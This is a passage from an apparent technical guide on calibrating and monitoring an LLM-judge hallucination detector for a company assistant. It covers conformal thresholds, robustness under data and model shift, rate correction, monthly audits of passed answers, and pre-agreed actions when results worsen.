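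A limit on misses requires hallucinated answers instead. Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, use only hallucinated answers to calibrate a detector for recall. With the n answers' scores sorted from lowest to highest and a miss limit of α, the threshold is the score at position (n + 1) × α, rounded down. The detector flags that score and everything above it. With the company's 50 hallucinated development answers and a 10% limit, the position is 5, so the detector flags 46 of the 50. That threshold falls between 0.1 and 0.3 in the threshold table, where the judge also flags between 24% and 50% of correct answers. For a 1% limit, the company would need at least 99 hallucinated answers. With fewer, the position rounds down to zero, and the only safe rule is to flag everything.

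Limiting either false alarms or missed hallucinations does not limit the other. In *The Detectability Gap* (2026), a detector with its false alarm rate held to 30% or less caught 66%, 69% and 88% of hallucinations on three sets of questions.

The basic guarantee is also an average over many possible calibration samples. If a team uses 50 hallucinations to set a threshold for 80% recall, the true recall will usually be between 69% and 90%. The p-value method of Li, Magesh and Veeravalli offers a stricter guarantee, which holds with a chosen probability for the team's actual calibration sample. The required sample size depends on the number of detectors and the chosen error limits, not on the model or dataset.

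Both versions require the new answer to be as likely as any calibration answer to have the highest score, the second highest, and so on. Statisticians call this condition exchangeability. If the calibration answers are a random sample of last month's answers, the condition holds for the rest of that month's, but it may not hold for next month's.

### What happens to the guarantee when the data change

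Wang, Bakman and colleagues calibrated hallucination detectors on equal numbers of trivia and mathematics questions answered by Llama-3-8B, then varied the proportions across 100 test sets. Average recall stayed roughly on target, but recall in individual test sets varied widely. At a fixed threshold, recall falls whenever errors that are harder to detect become more common.

The researchers reduced the variation by giving more weight to calibration questions that resembled the new one. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) also reports more reliable results from this kind of weighting. Weighting can help when the mix of familiar topics changes, but few calibration questions will resemble a wholly new topic.

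A guarantee can fail even when the questions and the model stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested eight small models on multiple-choice and classification questions, changing only the temperature and the quantization (the precision of the model's stored numbers). For each question, conformal calibration produced a set of options that should contain the right one 90% of the time.

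On difficult exam questions, the sets contained the right option 90.2% of the time when calibration and use had the same settings. When the settings differed, the average fell to 63.9%, and the worst mismatch gave 50.8%. The loss was much smaller on common-sense questions, and some mismatches raised the figure. The method wasn't a hallucination detector, and it relied on probabilities that temperature directly alters. A judge that reads finished text is probably less sensitive to temperature than a detector based on token probabilities. Doula and Mühlhäuser also calibrated under every setting and used the most cautious threshold, which restored the target in nearly every case but made the sets larger. For a detector with a limit on misses, the same approach would cause more false alarms.

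Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested a version that deletes doubtful claims from an answer. A program scores each claim, and calibration sets a threshold so that every remaining claim is true in a chosen share of answers. When the calibration claims came from GPT-4 and the test answers from Qwen3-4B, the share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. The change of model may not be the only cause, because people checked the GPT-4 claims while GPT-5-nano checked the Qwen3-4B claims.

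The same researchers replaced some true claims with plausible false ones, and the share of fully correct answers dropped sharply. When they added enough false claims to the calibration data, the filter met its target again, but it deleted every claim in many more answers. An empty answer counts as fully correct, so a system can meet the target without telling the user anything.

Recalibration can't fix a failed search either. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) concludes that its method's assumption about the evidence doesn't hold when retrieval fails. The company can use conformal calibration to choose a starting threshold, but that threshold needs the same checks after launch as one chosen by cost.

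### Estimating the hallucination rate from the flags

After launch, the team knows what share of answers the judge flags, but not how many are hallucinated. The two are related:

flagged share = hallucination rate × recall + (1 − hallucination rate) × false alarm rate

Solving for the hallucination rate gives the correction already used for the detector's count:

hallucination rate = (flagged share − false alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false alarm rate)

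*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* traces this formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. With the vendor's 80% recall and 10% false alarm rate, the formula correctly gave 5%.

Now suppose recall slips to 55% and the false alarm rate rises to 25% without anyone noticing. The true hallucination rate is still 5%, but the detector flags 26.5% of answers. With the old error rates, the formula gives (26.5 − 10) ÷ 70 ≈ 24%. The team would think hallucinations had become almost five times as common, and might spend weeks looking for a fault in the assistant when the problem was in the detector. With the new error rates, the formula gives (26.5 − 25) ÷ (55 − 25) = 5%, but the team can find those rates only by labelling new answers.

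Small errors in the assumed rates also matter, especially in the false alarm rate. If the false alarm rate is really 11% instead of the assumed 10%, the estimate rises from 5% to 6.4%. If recall is really 70% instead of the assumed 80%, the estimate falls only from 5% to 4.3%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) also finds that false alarms dominate the error when the problem is rare.

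Reusing error rates for a new model is particularly risky. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had LLM judges grade answers to biology questions by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. For one judge, the gap between the two rates in the formula's denominator was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge's uncorrected verdicts put it 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models with the same error rates put it 33 points behind. Using separate error rates removed the false certainty, but the interval for the difference in accuracy then ran from about −64 to +53 points.

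The formula can also return impossible values. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of four corrected rates on a film dataset fell below zero because one of the error rates was estimated from only three labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces such negative estimates with zero. A team monitoring a live system should investigate them instead, because the false alarm rate used in the formula may be out of date. The team should also report a confidence interval with the corrected estimate, using the method in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025).

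### Why the team must also audit the answers that pass

As in the original test, reviewing only the flagged answers lets you measure precision but not how many errors the detector misses. If the assistant starts making a new kind of error 200 times a day and the detector never catches it, reviewers won't see any of those errors.

| Per 10,000 answers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 500 | 700 |
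| Caught | 400 | 400 |
| False alarms | 950 | 930 |
| Flagged share | 13.5% | 13.3% |
| Precision | 30% | 30% |
| Missed | 100 | 300 |
| Passed answers that are wrong | 1.2% | 3.5% |

The flagged share and precision hardly change while the number of misses triples. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which an LLM judge in a live transaction system found only about a fifth of the known problem patterns. It flagged nothing in one part of the data, so its flags can't be used to estimate a rate there.

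Each month, the company therefore draws a random sample of 400 answers that the judge passed. In the final sample, 1.2% of passed answers were wrong, so the team expects about five errors among the 400. If the rate rose to 3.5%, the team would expect about 14.

The team will investigate if a monthly audit finds ten or more errors. If the error rate hasn't changed, chance will produce that many in about 2% of months, so the probability of at least one false alarm in a year is more than one in five. If the rate has risen to 3.5%, the audit will find at least ten errors nearly nine times in ten. An audit of 50 answers would be much weaker, because even at the higher rate it would find no errors in 17% of months.

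The team adds 100 flagged answers and mixes them in, so that labellers can't tell which ones the judge flagged. Labelling all 500 answers at three minutes each takes 25 hours and costs €1,000 a month. The results also give a rough estimate of recall. In the example with the new kind of error, the judge flags 1,330 answers with 30% precision, so it catches about 400 hallucinations. It passes 8,670 answers with an error rate of 3.5%, so it misses about 300. Recall is therefore about 57%. When the audit finds a wrong answer, someone should tell the employee who received it.

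### Changes that call for a new test

A monthly audit finds problems only after employees have read the answers, so when the company knows about a change in advance, it should test before the change goes live.

| Change | What may happen | What the team needs |
|---|---|---|
| Generating model or its settings | new errors, or the same errors in different wording | new answers and new labels |
| Assistant's prompt | longer answers, more refusals or more advice from outside the documents | new answers and new labels |
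| Document collection | longer, conflicting or outdated passages | labelled answers about the new documents |
| User group | new topics or languages, and a different base rate | labelled answers to that group's questions |
| Judge's version or instructions | different scores for the same answers | a new run on the saved labelled answers |

A new judge is the cheapest change to test because, as Fiedler points out, a team can run it on the existing labelled answers without paying for more labels. A new generating model writes different answers, so the old labels no longer apply. The team can run the new model on saved questions and passages, then label its answers before any employee sees them.

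Published evidence on model upgrades is mixed. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a detector trained on GPT-4o-mini's mathematical answers also worked well on mathematical answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5-7B. This is evidence about a new model on a familiar task.

Even if a detector has kept working through several model upgrades, the next one could make it fail. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), a detector of AI-written text trained on GPT-4's rewrites caught only 0.2% of GPT-5.4's at a false alarm rate of 1%. Yet one trained on GPT-4o caught 99.5% of the rewrites by Llama 3.3, which comes from a different company. Detectors trained on earlier versions worked for most new ones, and the worst failures coincided with the largest changes in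 vocabulary. Such detectors look for style, so a judge that compares answers with passages is probably less affected by upgrades.

Newer models don't necessarily fix a detector's old weaknesses. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that even with newer versions of models that describe images, a word's position in the description was competitive with methods that read internal states at predicting hallucination.

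More wrong answers can get through to a new user group even if the detector works as well as before. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) compared English with other languages. On questions about capitals and countries, the models' accuracy fell by as much as 45% to 90% in Bengali and Urdu, while the detectors' AUROC usually fell by only about 5% to 10%. For example, if the base rate of wrong answers rose from 5% to 20% and a detector kept its 80% recall and 10% false alarm rate, the share of passed answers that are wrong would rise from 1.2% to 5.3%.

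None of these studies compared how well a judge that reads company documents performs before and after the assistant it checks is upgraded, so the company needs to make that comparison itself.

### What the team can watch without labels

Between audits, the team can track the share of answers flagged, the spread of risk scores, answer length, refusals, topics, languages and searches that return no results. The judge flagged 14.5% of the final sample. If the first departments ask 1,000 questions a day, chance alone will move the daily share between about 12% and 17%. If it stayed at 20% for a week, the team would need to find out why.

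The team can also run the judge on the same saved answers every week. If many verdicts change, the supplier has probably altered the judge or its settings. This check needs no new labels, but it can't reveal a change in the assistant.

None of these signals measures recall, the false alarm rate or the true hallucination rate, so the audit is still needed when they are steady. A sudden change in any of them is a reason to label answers early.

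### Deciding in advance what to do about bad results

The team sets its limits before launch, so that nobody is tempted to loosen them to excuse a bad month. At the judge's measured false alarm rate, the service breaks even if 185 wrong answers out of 10,000 get through, which is about 2.1% of passed answers. Ten errors in an audit of 400 answers would put the estimate at 2.5%, above the break-even rate. With 15 errors, even the low end of the 95% interval, 2.3%, would be above it.

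| Result | Action |
|---|---|
| Up to 9 errors among 400 passed answers | continue |
| 10 to 14 errors | label a new random sample of flagged and passed answers within two weeks |
| 15 or more errors | stop showing generated answers at once, then label a new sample |
| The new sample shows that the judge still ranks answers well, but its error rates have moved | choose a new threshold on half the sample and confirm it on the other half |
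| No threshold meets the original cost and recall requirements, or answer length does as well as the judge | replace the judge with another candidate that passes the full acceptance test |
| No candidate passes | withdraw the detector |

The team doesn't have to close the whole service if it fails on one topic. If the errors cluster in questions about pensions, for example, the team can send those questions to the personnel department, as it already does with parental leave, and retest the remaining topics.

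The service loses money without a detector, so withdrawing the detector means also withdrawing the generated answers, unless a person checks each one. The search program can keep running and still give employees links to the relevant handbook pages.
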